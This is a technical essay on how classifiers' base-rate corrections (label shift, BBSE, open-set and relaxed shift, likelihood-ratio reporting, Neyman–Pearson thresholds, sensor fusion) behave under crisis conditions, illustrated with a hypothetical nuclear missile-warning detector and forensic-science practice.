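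Whether the textbook rule holds depends on why prevalence has changed. The error rates can stay the same if more people catch the same disease with the same severity, but not if the whole population moves closer to illness. In the model, the likelihood ratio of a positive result falls as prevalence rises, so a correction that changes only the base rate raises the probability too much. In an extreme case, if the odds of disease rose tenfold, from 1:99 to 10:99, while the likelihood ratio fell from 99 to 9.9, the probability of disease after a positive result would still be 0.5. A label-shift correction would raise it to 0.91.

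International tension might have a similar effect on missile warning. It can make an attack more likely while also making non-attacks look more like attacks, because states fire more conventional missiles, and in larger salvos. The medical model doesn't apply directly, because a nuclear attack isn't just a high value on a scale of tension. But if both changes happened together, a corrected detector would overestimate the probability that an event resembling an attack was one.

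An epidemic can violate label shift in other ways. *RLSbench* notes that as the share of positive COVID-19 tests changed, so did treatment, the ages of infected people and the virus. In Lipton and colleagues' January clinic, BBSE's estimate of 8.3% assumed a hit rate of 60% and a false-flag rate of 0.04%. With the same 5% flag rate, the true figure would be 16.6% if a new kind of pneumonia were harder to see and the hit rate had fallen to 30%. It would be 6.8% if other winter illnesses had instead raised the false-flag rate to 1%.

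Hospitals have faced this kind of ambiguity with warning software. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted alerts from a model for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before and during the COVID-19 pandemic. We can't tell from the alert count alone whether sepsis increased or more patients had COVID-19, which can cause some of the same signs, such as fever and rapid breathing.

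In an invented example, a model flags 70% of patients with sepsis and 8% of the rest, and 5% of patients have sepsis. COVID-19 patients then come to make up a fifth of those without sepsis, and the model flags 30% of them. Its overall false-flag rate rises to 12.4%, and BBSE estimates that 11.7% of patients have sepsis, although the true share is still 5%. Doctors could find the mistake by reviewing a sample of patients' records and measuring the hit and false-flag rates again. A warning centre could remeasure its false-flag rate once it knew that the missiles weren't part of a nuclear attack, but it would have no real attacks from which to measure a new hit rate.

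## Can changed signatures be detected or modelled?

Unlabelled events can reveal some changes in signatures. Analysts can check whether an accurate base rate reproduces the whole distribution of new sensor data, not just the number of flags, as it should if label shift holds. If it doesn't, they can switch to a model that lets signatures change in limited ways. Researchers have proposed several such models, but each replaces the label-shift assumption with another that a warning centre would have to justify.

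### The kernel test

In an appendix to their 2018 paper, Lipton and colleagues describe a check on the label-shift assumption. It gives each labelled source event BBSE's estimated weight for its class, ŵ(y), and compares the reweighted source data with the new events. The comparison uses a kernel k, a function that measures how similar two events are:

‖ (1/n) Σᵢ ŵ(yᵢ) k(φ(xᵢ), ·) − (1/m) Σⱼ k(φ(x′ⱼ), ·) ‖.

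Here φ reduces the sensor data to a set of features, the xᵢ are the n source events, and the x′ⱼ are the m new ones. For any reference event, the first term is the weighted average similarity of the source events to it, and the second is the average similarity of the new events to it. The norm combines the differences over all possible reference events. Under label shift, the norm should be no larger than random error in the samples and weights would produce. The features must carry more information than a flag, because BBSE chooses its weights to match the flag rate exactly.

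The earlier detector, which gives a strong reading, a weak reading or none, illustrates what the test can find. Suppose again that there are no attacks and that the false-flag rate has risen from 0.01 to 0.03, so BBSE estimates a base rate of 2.1%. The table compares the readings this estimate implies with those that would occur on average.

| Reading, per 10,000 events | Implied by the BBSE estimate | Actual, if the extra false flags are weak | Actual, if the extra false flags are strong |
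|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 201 | 10 | 210 |
| Weak | 99 | 290 | 90 |
| None | 9,700 | 9,700 | 9,700 |

If the extra flags are weak, the mismatch is obvious even with 400 events, because the estimate implies eight strong readings and analysts would most likely see none. If the extra flags are strong, the differences are within sampling error even with 10,000 events. The test therefore misses the more dangerous change, in which non-attacks have come to resemble attacks.

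Lipton and colleagues note that neither label shift nor covariate shift holds when an unobserved variable affects both the class and the measurements. International tension could be such a variable. They add that label shift may still be a good approximation in a small sample. But a small sample also weakens the test, so passing it on a day with few events gives little reassurance.

The test can't check the attack signature until an attack begins. With no attacks among the new events, the correct weight for the attack class is zero, and the simulated attacks drop out of the reweighted source data, so replacing them with completely different simulations would give the same result. A few attacks would hardly help. If 1% of 400 events were attacks, an increase in subtype B's share of attacks from 10% to 70% would raise the expected number of subtype B missiles from 0.4 to 2.8, which would be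 hard to notice among about four false flags.

### Different explanations for the same data

Suppose 1,000 new events include 30 strong readings, 70 weak ones and 900 with no reading. At least three explanations fit these counts exactly, and a larger sample or a better test would not show which one is correct.

| | No attacks | 20 attacks | 50 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack readings (strong / weak / none) | – | 20 / 0 / 0 | 20 / 30 / 0 |
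| Non-attack readings (strong / weak / none) | 30 / 70 / 900 | 10 / 70 / 900 | 10 / 40 / 900 |
| Attack base rate | 0 | 2% | 5% |
| Probability of attack after a strong reading | 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Probability of attack after a weak reading | 0 | 0 | 0.43 |

It is easy to construct more. Let m(x) be the observed distribution of sensor data. Choose any attack signature a(x) and any base rate b small enough that b a(x) never exceeds m(x). The non-attack signature

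( m(x) − b a(x) ) / (1 − b)

then reproduces the observed data perfectly. A million events would pin down m(x) more precisely without favouring any of these explanations. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) calls the general problem ill-posed for this reason. To get a single answer, analysts have to rule out some explanations before they look at the data, and the models below differ in which ones they rule out.

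### Subtypes as separate labels

The smallest change is to keep the label-shift assumption but apply it to subclasses. *Class and subclass probability re-estimation to adapt a classifier* (2011) assumes that each class consists of several subclasses and that only the subclasses' shares change. The method re-estimates those shares from unlabelled data and adjusts the classifier's outputs without retraining it, which would suit a warning centre in a crisis.

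This is broadly the EM loop with a probability for each subtype. When the loop stops, analysts add the probabilities of the attack subtypes to get the probability of attack.

In the earlier example, the adversary switches from 10% subtype B to 70%, and the true attack base rate is 1%. Suppose the detector gives an A flag to 98% of A missiles, a B flag to 68% of B missiles, and each kind of flag to 0.5% of non-attacks. In 10,000 events it would produce about 79 A flags and 97 B flags. If neither subtype ever gets the other's flag, those counts are consistent only with A missiles making up 0.3% of events and B missiles 0.7%. A sensor reading that B missiles produce but A missiles don't, and that originally scored 0.99, would then get the correct probability of 0.88, compared with 0.45 from the ordinary BBSE correction.

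The 2011 paper tested the method with a neural network on synthetic and remote-sensing data. The method adapted better to the new conditions than methods that re-estimate only class shares. An earlier version, *Improving Classification under Changes in Class and Within-Class Distributions*, reported a similar advantage, and about equal performance when the mixture of subclasses had not changed. These results support using subclasses even when analysts are unsure whether the mixture has changed, although the tests didn't involve a class as rare as nuclear attacks.

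Estimating the shares of more subtypes requires more data. The standard error in B's share is about 0.15 percentage points with 10,000 events, but 0.7 points with 400 events, which is as large as the share itself. Before an attack, every attack subtype has a share of zero, so there is no new mixture to estimate. Each subtype still has its own likelihood ratio against non-attacks, which doesn't depend on how often the builders simulated that subtype.

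The subtypes must also be distinguishable. *Robust Label Shift Quantification* (2025) states this condition as linear independence, meaning that no label's signature can be a weighted combination of the others. It does little harm if two attack subtypes look identical, because both are attacks and their combined share can still be measured. But the method can't separate a nuclear missile from a conventional one with the same signature.

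The method would be most useful for non-attacks in a conventional war. In the earlier example, ballistic missiles rose from 1% of non-attacks to 30%, which raised the false-flag rate from 0.15% to 1.6%. If the detector can separate missiles from false tracks, a few hundred events are enough to measure that rise and update the false-flag rate. But the missiles would have to resemble those in the source data.

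### One unseen class

Open-set label shift allows the new data to contain one class that was absent from training. A warning centre could treat an adversary's new weapon as that class. It could even discard the simulated attacks and treat every nuclear attack as the unseen class, so that errors in the simulations would no longer matter.

With non-attacks as the only known class, their largest possible share of the new events is

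minₓ m(x) / p(x|non-attack).

If 99% of non-attacks give no reading and 98.01% of the new events give none, non-attacks can make up at most 98.01/99, or 99%, of the new events, so the unseen class makes up at least 1%. To turn this minimum into an estimate, analysts need an assumption about the unseen class, and *Mixture Proportion Estimation and PU Learning* (2021) explains that without one the share isn't identifiable. The usual assumption is that the unseen class isn't itself a mixture of the known class and something else, which here means that the new weapon always produces a reading. If the weapon still made up 1% of events but 30% of its missiles produced no reading, 98.31% of events would have none, and the estimate would fall to 0.7%.

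*Domain Adaptation under Open Set Label Shift* (2022) uses similar conditions for several known classes. These require some region of the data where the unseen class never appears. Under strong positivity, each known class has a region from which analysts can estimate its share separately. Under separability, they can estimate all the known shares jointly from one region. Once they know the shares, they can also recover the probability that each event belongs to each class.

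Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Semiparametric Learning from Open-Set Label Shift Data*, allow the unseen class to overlap with the known ones everywhere. They instead assume a density-ratio model, in which a formula with a few unknown parameters links the classes' distributions. They fit the parameters with an EM algorithm and also give confidence intervals for the class shares. In simulations and an application to real data, their method produced better estimates and classification than existing methods. However, nobody could check the formula in advance for a secret weapon.

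All these versions work only if the unlabelled data contain the unseen class. In the example with a 1% share, 400 events would give a standard error of 0.7 percentage points, so an attack by a few missiles could easily go unnoticed.

They also assume that the known classes' signatures haven't changed. If a conventional war raises the false-flag rate from 1% to 3%, the share of events with no reading falls to 97%, and the method estimates that 2% of events belong to an unseen class. The war has produced something new, but it isn't a nuclear attack. The same could have happened when Russia first fired its Oreshnik missile.

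### Small changes in every signature

Relaxed label shift lets both signatures change a little. Wu and colleagues give the definition from *RLSbench*, in which D is a measure of distance between distributions and ε is a limit:

max over y of D( p(x|y), q(x|y) ) ≤ ε.

When ε is zero, the definition reduces to ordinary label shift. It specifies which changes are allowed but doesn't provide an algorithm for correcting them.

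If D is total variation distance, the largest difference in the probability that two distributions give to any event, the limit leads directly to a range for the base rate. The hit rate and false-flag rate can each move by at most ε, so BBSE's error is at most

ε / (s − f),

apart from sampling error. Suppose that s is 0.95, f is 0.01 and ε is 0.01. If the detector flags 1% of new events, the base rate could be anywhere from zero to 1.1%. At the upper end, an event with a likelihood ratio of 99 would have a probability of 0.52, and even that assumes that the ratio itself is still correct. To keep the error below one in a thousand, ε would have to be less than 0.00094.

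A limit that small is hard to justify even for ordinary photographs. Wu and colleagues considered using CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.1, which contain images of the same ten kinds of object collected at different times, as an example of relaxed label shift. After looking at the images, they judged that the differences might be too large for a small ε, so they altered test images to control the size of the change.

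A change of attack plan would be far outside any useful limit. If the builders' simulated attacks are 95% silo missiles and the adversary launches only submarine missiles, the distance between the old and new attack signatures is up to 0.95. The greatest possible distance is 1, so a limit wide enough for this change would allow almost any attack signature. The relaxed model is better suited to a gradual change in sensor noise or a slightly different mix of routine launches. Analysts could use past crises to set a limit for non-attacks, but they would have to guess the limit for attacks.

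### Label shift combined with covariate shift

Factorizable joint shift allows both the classes and the sensor data to change in frequency. The model, which He and colleagues proposed, writes the new probability of each combination of data and class as

q(x, y) = h(x) g(y) p(x, y).

This is label shift if h is constant and covariate shift if g is constant. *Factorizable Joint Shift Revisited* (Tasche, 2026) builds on an observation by Dong and colleagues to show that every shift of this kind is equivalent to a label shift followed by a covariate shift. The likelihood ratio for attack can change, but only by the same factor for all sensor data.

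This model describes some changes in how a warning system collects data. If a looser reporting rule lets through twice as many dim plumes, whether or not they come from attacks, h(x) doubles for dim plumes. Closer observation of certain launch sites could have a similar effect. The model doesn't cover an adversary's switch from silos to submarines, because that makes submarine launches more common among attacks but not among non-attacks. Tasche also assumes that anything impossible in the source data remains impossible in the new data, which excludes a weapon that the detector's builders never simulated.

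The model is too flexible to determine the base rate, because for any choice of g, some h makes the model match the observed sensor data. Suppose half of the training events were attacks, with a strong reading in 99% of the attacks and 1% of the non-attacks, and 3% of new events have a strong reading. Each row below matches that 3% exactly.

| Assumed shift | g(attack) / g(non-attack) | Base rate | Probability after a strong reading |
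|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift only | 1 | 3.9% | 0.99 |
| Label shift only | 0.021 | 2.0% | 0.67 |
| Both | 0.000001 | 0.0003% | 0.0001 |

Tasche narrows the possibilities by requiring g to equal the ratio of new to old base rates, which means the covariate-shift step must leave the base rates unchanged. With this requirement, his algorithm for categorical labels is the EM loop from 2002, and he extends it to continuous labels. He proves that each round leaves the implied distribution of sensor data at least as close to the observed one, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, as it was before.

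This means EM's result is an approximate fit under label shift but can also be part of an exact fit under factorizable joint shift, with the same base rate. Analysts who saw a mismatch in the kernel test could therefore keep their EM estimate and attribute the mismatch to h(x). They would be right only if the requirement on g held, which the unlabelled data can't confirm.

Retasking sensors could easily break the requirement. Suppose that 80% of attacks and 10% of non-attacks come from a few launch sites, and that closer observation doubles the number of events recorded there. Recorded attacks rise by a factor of 1.8 and recorded non-attacks by a factor of 1.1. The odds that a recorded event is an attack rise by a factor of about 1.6, even though the adversary's behaviour has not changed.

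### The number of labels needed without a model

If analysts don't trust any of these models, they need labelled events from the crisis itself. Han, Qu and colleagues (2026) calculate how many in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*. They study prediction sets, which are sets of labels like those Li and colleagues tested. For an attack detector, the set could be "attack", "non-attack" or both. They require the set to include the true label for a chosen share of cases in each class, such as 90%, so a classifier that does well on non-attacks can't make up for failing on attacks.

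A classifier that always returned both labels would meet this requirement but be useless. To return smaller sets, the classifier needs a threshold for each class, and Han and colleagues prove that unlabelled data can't always determine it. They construct two situations with the same labelled source data and the same unlabelled new data but different correct thresholds. Without labels for the new data, any rule that meets the requirement in both situations has to return unnecessarily large sets in one of them. They note that this doesn't rule out label-free methods when label shift or another known restriction holds.

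Two experiments show that a good average can hide a failing class. In the first, a classifier's thresholds were set on clip art and tested on photographs. With one threshold for all 65 classes, the sets of predicted labels included the true label 98.1% of the time on average, but only 19.2% of the time for the worst class. Separate thresholds for each class raised the worst figure to 86.4%. In the second experiment, on recognising human actions in data from different sensors, separate thresholds didn't help and the worst class stayed at about zero. The source thresholds alone gave no way to predict whether separate thresholds would help.

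With labels from the new data, their method can return useful sets. For K classes, a permitted error rate α and a permitted failure probability δ, the minimum number of labelled events per class is

log(δ / 2K) / log(1 − α),

rounded up. For attack and non-attack, with α at 0.10 and δ at 0.05, this comes to 42. Lowering α to 0.01 raises it to 437, and lowering it to 0.001 raises it to 4,380. These numbers allow a threshold but don't guarantee an accurate one. For that, halving the permitted error in the threshold takes about four times as many labels.

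If analysts label events as they arrive, rare classes also increase the number of events they need to label. Han and colleagues give a sufficient condition under which about 9,800 labelled events would be enough to meet the 90% requirement if 1% were attacks, and 98 million if one in a million were.

A warning centre would quickly get labels for non-attacks. The longest missile flight time Sankaran gives is 35 minutes, so within an hour the crew would normally know that a launch had not been a nuclear attack. During a large conventional war, they could collect 42 such labels in a day or less. Labels for attacks would arrive when warheads exploded, too late for the decision the detector was meant to inform.

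Without labelled attacks, the method sets an infinite threshold for "attack" and includes that label in every set. The detector could then return "attack" or "attack or non-attack", but could never rule out an attack. Simulated attacks would allow a finite threshold only if their signature matched that of real attacks.

Fresh non-attack labels would still help with BBSE. Suppose that 12 of the last 400 confirmed non-attacks were flagged, so analysts raise their estimate of the false-flag rate from 0.01 to 0.03. If the next 400 events also contain 12 flags, BBSE estimates a base rate of zero instead of 2.1%. The standard error is about 1.3 percentage points because both batches are small. With fresh labels, the signatures need to stay the same only from one batch to the next, rather than from peacetime to the crisis. The first large salvo of a conventional war could violate even that weaker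 condition before the crew had labelled any of its missiles.

### Changes that each repair covers

The table matches the repairs to the changes that a crisis could bring.

| Change in a crisis | Most suitable repair | What it still requires |
|---|---|---|
| More conventional missiles of known types | Subtypes as labels, or fresh non-attack labels | Enough events of each type |
| A different mix of simulated attack subtypes | Subtypes as labels | Attack events, which appear only once the attack has begun |
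| A weapon that the builders never simulated | Open-set label shift | Several launches, and other evidence that the weapon is nuclear |
| Slight changes in sensor noise or routine launches | Relaxed label shift | A justified limit, smaller than the base rate of interest |
| Retasked sensors or looser reporting rules | Factorizable joint shift | Changes that depend only on the sensor data, and a restriction on g |

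None of the repairs can distinguish a nuclear missile from a conventional one with the same plume, launch site and trajectory. They also can't count weapons that produce no sensor event. An attack on the sensors would defeat most of the repairs too, because it could change every signature at once and cut off the data needed to estimate the change.

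## What can a detector report when the base rate cannot be estimated?

If the builders of a detector can't estimate the attack base rate from recent events, they still have to decide what the detector should report. They could keep the peacetime base rate, re-estimate it automatically and accept the errors, report only a likelihood ratio, or use a flagging rule that needs no base rate estimate. All four options depend on the signatures, but they go wrong in different ways when a crisis changes conditions.

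### Keeping the peacetime base rate

With a fixed base rate, a detector always gives the same probability for the same sensor data, and a burst of false flags can't raise the probability for every other event. When a conventional war tripled the false-flag rate in the earlier example, BBSE's correction led to 12 false alarms in 400 events, while keeping the peacetime base rate led to none.

However, a frozen base rate is also an assumption, and it is least plausible in a crisis. How much harm this assumption does depends on how strong the sensor evidence usually is. *The distribution of calibrated likelihood-ratios in speaker recognition* (van Leeuwen and Brümmer, 2013) proves that if the logarithm of a calibrated likelihood ratio has a normal distribution in one class, it also has one in the other, with the same variance and the opposite mean. This makes the harm easy to calculate. Real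 scores may not fit this pattern, but suppose the familiar detector's scores do, and that it flags 95% of attacks and 1% of non-attacks.

The likelihood ratio would then exceed a million for only 7% of attack events. A detector with its base rate fixed at one in a million would give the other 93% a probability of attack below 0.5. If the true base rate had risen to one in a hundred, a detector using that rate would give about 80% of attack events a probability above 0.5.

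### Correcting automatically

Lipton and colleagues recommend BBSE as a default tool and call it "one of the first things to try" even when label shift doesn't hold. They contrast it with a rival reweighting method whose weights lack a theoretical justification.

A rough correction can also be closer to the truth than no correction. In the earlier example, where war tripled the false-flag rate and the true base rate was one in a thousand, BBSE made the prior odds 23 times too high. A base rate frozen at one in a million would have made them 1,000 times too low. But if the true base rate had stayed at one in a million, the frozen rate would have been right and BBSE's odds would have been more than 20,000 times too high. Builders can't tell in advance which case they will face.

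Lipton and colleagues' procedure keeps the old base rate, by setting every weight to 1, if the smallest singular value of the confusion matrix is below a chosen limit. They also accept that a biased classifier can be preferable to an unbiased one with very high variance. But the singular value comes from labelled source data, so this safeguard can detect poor separation between the classes but not a shortage of new events or a change in signatures.

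### Reporting a likelihood ratio

Forensic scientists have a similar problem. A glass examiner can measure how closely fragments from a suspect's coat match a broken window, but the measurements don't show how likely the suspect was to have broken it before anyone looked at the glass. *The Prosecutor's Fallacy and Expert Testimony* (2025) traces a solution to the statistician Dennis Lindley, who laid the groundwork for it in 1977. The expert reports a likelihood ratio, and the judge or jury supplies the prior odds:

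court's posterior odds = expert's likelihood ratio × court's prior odds.

Official guidance now follows this approach. The European Network of Forensic Science Institutes' *Guideline for Evaluative Reporting in Forensic Science* (2015) bases the evaluation of findings on a likelihood ratio. For England and Wales, the Forensic Science Regulator's *Forensic science activities* (2026) says that experts should typically express such conclusions as a likelihood ratio, in numbers or words. Speaker recognition, which tests whether two recordings contain the same voice, has also moved towards likelihood ratios. Van Leeuwen and Brümmer report that the US standards institute NIST asked entrants in its 2012 evaluation for likelihood ratios instead of yes-or-no decisions.

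An attack detector could report a likelihood ratio by dividing its output odds by its training odds. A detector trained on balanced data that gave an event a score of 0.99 would report a ratio of 99 in both peacetime and a crisis. This suits the warning chain, in which NORAD already weighs sensor data against intelligence. It also prevents double counting. If the detector raised its base rate because a war had produced more flags, an analyst who then raised the probability because of the war would be using some of the same evidence twice.

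People may misread a likelihood ratio of 99 as meaning that an attack is 99 times as likely as a non-attack, when at a base rate of one in a million the probability of attack is only about 0.0001. Lawyers call this mistake the prosecutor's fallacy. The Forensic Science Regulator suggests that experts' reports include a standard paragraph explaining that strong support for a proposition doesn't make it more likely than the alternative.

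### The alternative matters

A likelihood ratio does not depend on the attack base rate, but it still depends on both the attack and non-attack signatures. ENFSI warns that the choice of alternative hypothesis can inflate the ratio. For example, comparing the prosecution's account with "he has nothing to do with it" might give the largest ratio without addressing the real dispute.

For an attack detector, "non-attack" covers several alternatives. Take the earlier detector that flags 0.1% of false tracks and 5% of conventional missiles, and suppose that it flags 95% of attacks. A flag then has these likelihood ratios:

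| Alternative to attack | Likelihood ratio of a flag |
|---|---|
| False track | 950 |
| Conventional missile | 19 |
| Peacetime non-attacks (1% missiles) | 638 |
| Wartime non-attacks (30% missiles) | 61 |

A conventional war reduces the overall ratio by a factor of ten because that ratio still depends on base rates, namely how common each kind of non-attack is. The ratios for the two separate alternatives, 950 and 19, don't change with the mix, so the detector could report them separately. They would still be wrong if the new conventional missiles looked different from the old ones, or if real attacks looked different from simulated ones.

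### Whether to trust the reported ratio

*The Prosecutor's Fallacy and Expert Testimony* recommends that the court use the expert's ratio directly. Lund and Iyer (2024), in *The Influence of Validation Data on Logical and Scientific Interpretations*, argue instead that the expert's ratio is just another piece of information, and that recipients should work out their own ratio from how often the expert makes such a report when each proposition is true. Tests on cases with known answers should therefore affect how much weight recipients give the report.

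Validation results would limit how much weight a recipient gives to an attack detector's most extreme claims. Suppose that a detector reports a likelihood ratio of a million, and that in validation it gave such a report for all of 2,000 simulated attacks and none of 2,000 non-attacks. A recipient who started with flat priors for the rates of such reports in attacks and in non-attacks would treat the report as a likelihood ratio of about 2,000. That figure would still depend on how closely the simulated attacks resemble real ones.

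Forensic scientists find it hard to produce accurate likelihood ratios even when they have real examples of both propositions. In *Feature-Based Likelihood Ratios for Forensic Science*, Vergeer (2026) trained a standard statistical model as a neural network on measurements from 1,053 glass panels. This cut a measure of error in the ratios by a factor of 4.5 on average compared with similar systems, but a leading system of another design did 1.5 times better. The usual model assumes normal distributions, which fit glass measurements poorly, so its ratios are poorly calibrated.

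Van Leeuwen and Brümmer fitted their calibration to 427,375 labelled comparisons and tested it on about ten million others. A warning centre has no real attacks for such a test, but it can partly check the non-attack signature, because calibrated ratios average 1 across non-attacks. For example, if 1% of non-attacks have a ratio of 99 and the rest have a ratio of 1/99, the average is 1. If a war raises that 1% to 3%, the average rises to about 3, so the centre can detect the change from confirmed non-attacks. This check can't reveal errors in the simulated attacks, because any attack signature gives an average of 1 if the non-attack signature is right.

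### Rules that need no estimated base rate

Saerens and colleagues mention the min-max criterion as a way to avoid estimating the base rate. It uses the decision rule that would be best for the least favourable base rate, which is the one at which even the best rule makes the costliest errors. If misses and false flags count equally, the average error rate of a detector is

q(1 − s) + (1 − q) f,

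where q is the true base rate. Choosing the threshold so that 1 − s equals f makes this average the same for every q. The detector with normally distributed scores would then miss 2.4% of attacks and flag 2.4% of non-attacks. No change in the base rate could make it do worse, provided that the signatures stayed the same.

The min-max rule would produce many false flags because the least favourable base rate for this detector is one half. It would flag about nine in 400 non-attacks to guard against a share of attacks that nobody expects. If builders considered only base rates up to one in a hundred, the rule would flag events with a likelihood ratio above 99. It would then catch 80% of attacks and flag 0.08% of non-attacks, but the upper limit is itself an assumption about the base rate.

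Neyman–Pearson detection, which takes its name from the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, fixes the false-flag rate instead. Among all rules that keep within the chosen limit, the one with the highest hit rate flags events whose likelihood ratio exceeds a threshold. Builders don't need a base rate or a cost for each kind of error. For the same detector, stricter limits have these effects:

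| Limit on the false-flag rate | Hit rate | Expected false flags in 400 non-attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 4 |
| 0.1% | 81% | 0.4 |
| 0.01% | 60% | 0.04 |
| one in a million | 22% | 0.0004 |

The main advantage for missile warning is that builders can set the threshold from recordings of real non-attacks. If their simulated attacks are wrong, the detector will catch fewer attacks than they expect, but its false-flag rate will stay within the limit. Crews could also reset the threshold during a conventional war as they confirmed new events as non-attacks. Showing with 95% confidence that the false-flag rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 such events with no flags.

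Strict limits require accuracy at the top of the scale, where there are few examples. *Likelihood-ratio calibration using prior-weighted proper scoring rules* (Brümmer and Doddington, 2013) tested ways to calibrate speaker-recognition systems for this purpose. The results suggest that methods that give more weight to high thresholds may be more accurate than logistic regression, the standard choice and the basis of Platt scaling.

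US warning units already make a similar trade-off when they accept more false reports in theatre warning than in strategic warning. But a flag at a fixed false-flag rate doesn't show how likely an attack is. If that rate is limited to 1%, a flag from this detector has a likelihood ratio of 95, and anyone interpreting it still needs a base rate to work out the probability of an attack.

### One event under each design

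The table shows how each design would treat an event that scored 0.99 in balanced training. The BBSE column assumes unlimited events, so only changed signatures can cause an error.

| Situation | Correct probability | Peacetime base rate | BBSE correction | Likelihood ratio | Rule with a 1% false-flag limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peacetime, base rate of one in a million | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 99 (correct) | Flag |
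| Conventional war, same base rate, three times as many false flags | 0.00003 | 0.0001 | 0.68 | 99 (should be 33) | Flag, but the false-flag rate is 3% |
| Crisis, base rate of one in a hundred, same signatures | 0.5 | 0.0001 | 0.5 | 99 (correct) | Flag |
| Crisis, base rate of one in a hundred, unfamiliar mix of attacks | 0.88 | 0.0001 | 0.45 | 99 (should be 693) | Flag, but the hit rate is 77% |

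The likelihood ratio is wrong by a factor of three in the war and seven in the last crisis. Freezing the base rate makes the odds 10,000 times too low even when the signatures are unchanged, and BBSE makes them about 65,000 times too high in the war. The likelihood ratio has the smallest errors partly because it measures something narrower than the odds, and it leaves out most of the uncertainty about an attack.

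### A range of probabilities

ENFSI advises forensic scientists to consider how the likelihood ratio would change if they assigned different probabilities to the findings. An attack detector could do the same and also show the effect of different base rates. Suppose a ratio of 99 may be wrong by a factor of seven in either direction, as with unfamiliar attacks. The true ratio could then be anywhere from about 14 to 693.

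| Attack base rate | Posterior at a ratio of 14 | Posterior at a ratio of 99 | Posterior at a ratio of 693 |
|---|---|---|---|
| one in a million | 0.00001 | 0.0001 | 0.0007 |
| one in ten thousand | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| one in a thousand | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.41 |
| one in a hundred | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.88 |

The probability of attack could be anywhere from 0.00001 to 0.88. This range alone is almost useless, because it is consistent with both a routine false alarm and a probable attack. The table is more informative because it shows that uncertainty about the base rate changes the odds by a factor of 10,000, while uncertainty about the signatures changes them by a factor of 49. Better evidence about the base rate would therefore narrow the range much more than better simulations would.

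A shorter report could give the base rate at which an attack and a non-attack would be equally likely. For this event, that base rate is between about one in 700 and one in 15. An analyst who was confident that the true base rate was far below one in 700 could conclude that the event was probably not an attack, even without an exact figure.

Such a range is also more useful when the evidence is weak. If the reported ratio is 1, with the same sevenfold uncertainty, the probability of attack is below 0.07 at every base rate in the table. A ratio of a million would give a probability of at least 0.12 at every base rate, and more than 0.999 at a base rate of one in a hundred. However, builders can't verify a ratio that large for a single sensor with the data they are likely to have.

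The factor of seven is itself an assumption. With a factor of 70, as in the earlier example where builders made an attack subtype very rare in their simulations, the probability at a base rate of one in a hundred could be anywhere from 0.01 to 0.99. The detector's builders would have no basis for choosing any factor for an attack with a weapon they never simulated. Lund and Iyer's argument therefore also applies to a range of ratios, and its weight should depend on how well such ranges have performed in tests.

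### Adding a second sensor

Requiring confirmation from both infrared satellites and radar could strengthen the evidence enough to matter at low base rates. For readings x₁ and x₂, the combined likelihood ratio is

[ p(x₁|attack) / p(x₁|non-attack) ] × [ p(x₂|x₁, attack) / p(x₂|x₁, non-attack) ].

The second factor is the radar's ordinary likelihood ratio only if, within each class, the infrared reading carries no information about the radar reading. Van Leeuwen and Brümmer note that combining calibrated systems depends on the correlation between their scores. With normally distributed scores from two equally good sensors, combining two ratios of 99 gives:

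| Correlation within each class | Combined likelihood ratio | Posterior at a base rate of one in a thousand |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9,801 | 0.91 |
| 0.2 | 2,119 | 0.68 |
| 0.5 | 458 | 0.31 |
| 0.9 | 126 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 99 | 0.09 |

Sensors can be correlated within a class even if they have no faults in common, because the class is a mixture. Suppose that infrared and radar detectors each flag 95% of attacks, 0.1% of false tracks and 5% of conventional missiles, and that their errors are independent for each of these kinds of event. If both flag the same event, the results are:

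| | Peacetime | Conventional war |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional missiles' share of non-attacks | 1% | 30% |
| Ratio from either sensor alone | 638 | 61 |
| Product of the two ratios | 407,000 | 3,660 |
| Correct combined ratio | 34,700 | 1,200 |

The product is too high in both columns because, when there is no attack, an infrared flag makes it more likely that the event is a real missile, which radar is also more likely to flag. War also weakens the evidence from both sensors at once. A detector that still used the peacetime product would overstate the combined ratio by a factor of nearly 340.

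A change in the mix of attacks can also affect both sensors. Suppose each sensor flags 98% of attack subtype A and 68% of subtype B, independently within each subtype. If B's share rises from 10% to 70%, the chance that both sensors flag an attack falls from 91% to 61%, and the chance that neither does rises from 1% to 7%. Builders who assumed independence across the whole attack class would put the chance that neither does at only 0.25% under the original mix, so their detector would greatly overstate how strongly silence from both sensors counts against an attack.

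Sometimes there is no second sensor reading. Hayes reports that Strategic Command's 2011 instruction rates a sensor system's coverage green if it covers at least 75% of the threat area. Even a system rated green can therefore have gaps. Leaving out the missing sensor amounts to giving it a likelihood ratio of 1, which is correct only if attacks are as likely as non-attacks to pass through a gap. An adversary might choose to attack through one.

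A second sensor still helps to rule out errors that affect only one sensor, such as solar glare on an infrared satellite. In the example, two flags are about 900,000 times as likely from an attack as from a false track, and 361 times as likely from an attack as from a conventional missile. In the wartime case, with a base rate of one in a thousand, the second flag raises the probability of attack from 0.06 to 0.55. Neither sensor helps, however, if the conventional missile has the same plume and trajectory as a nuclear one.
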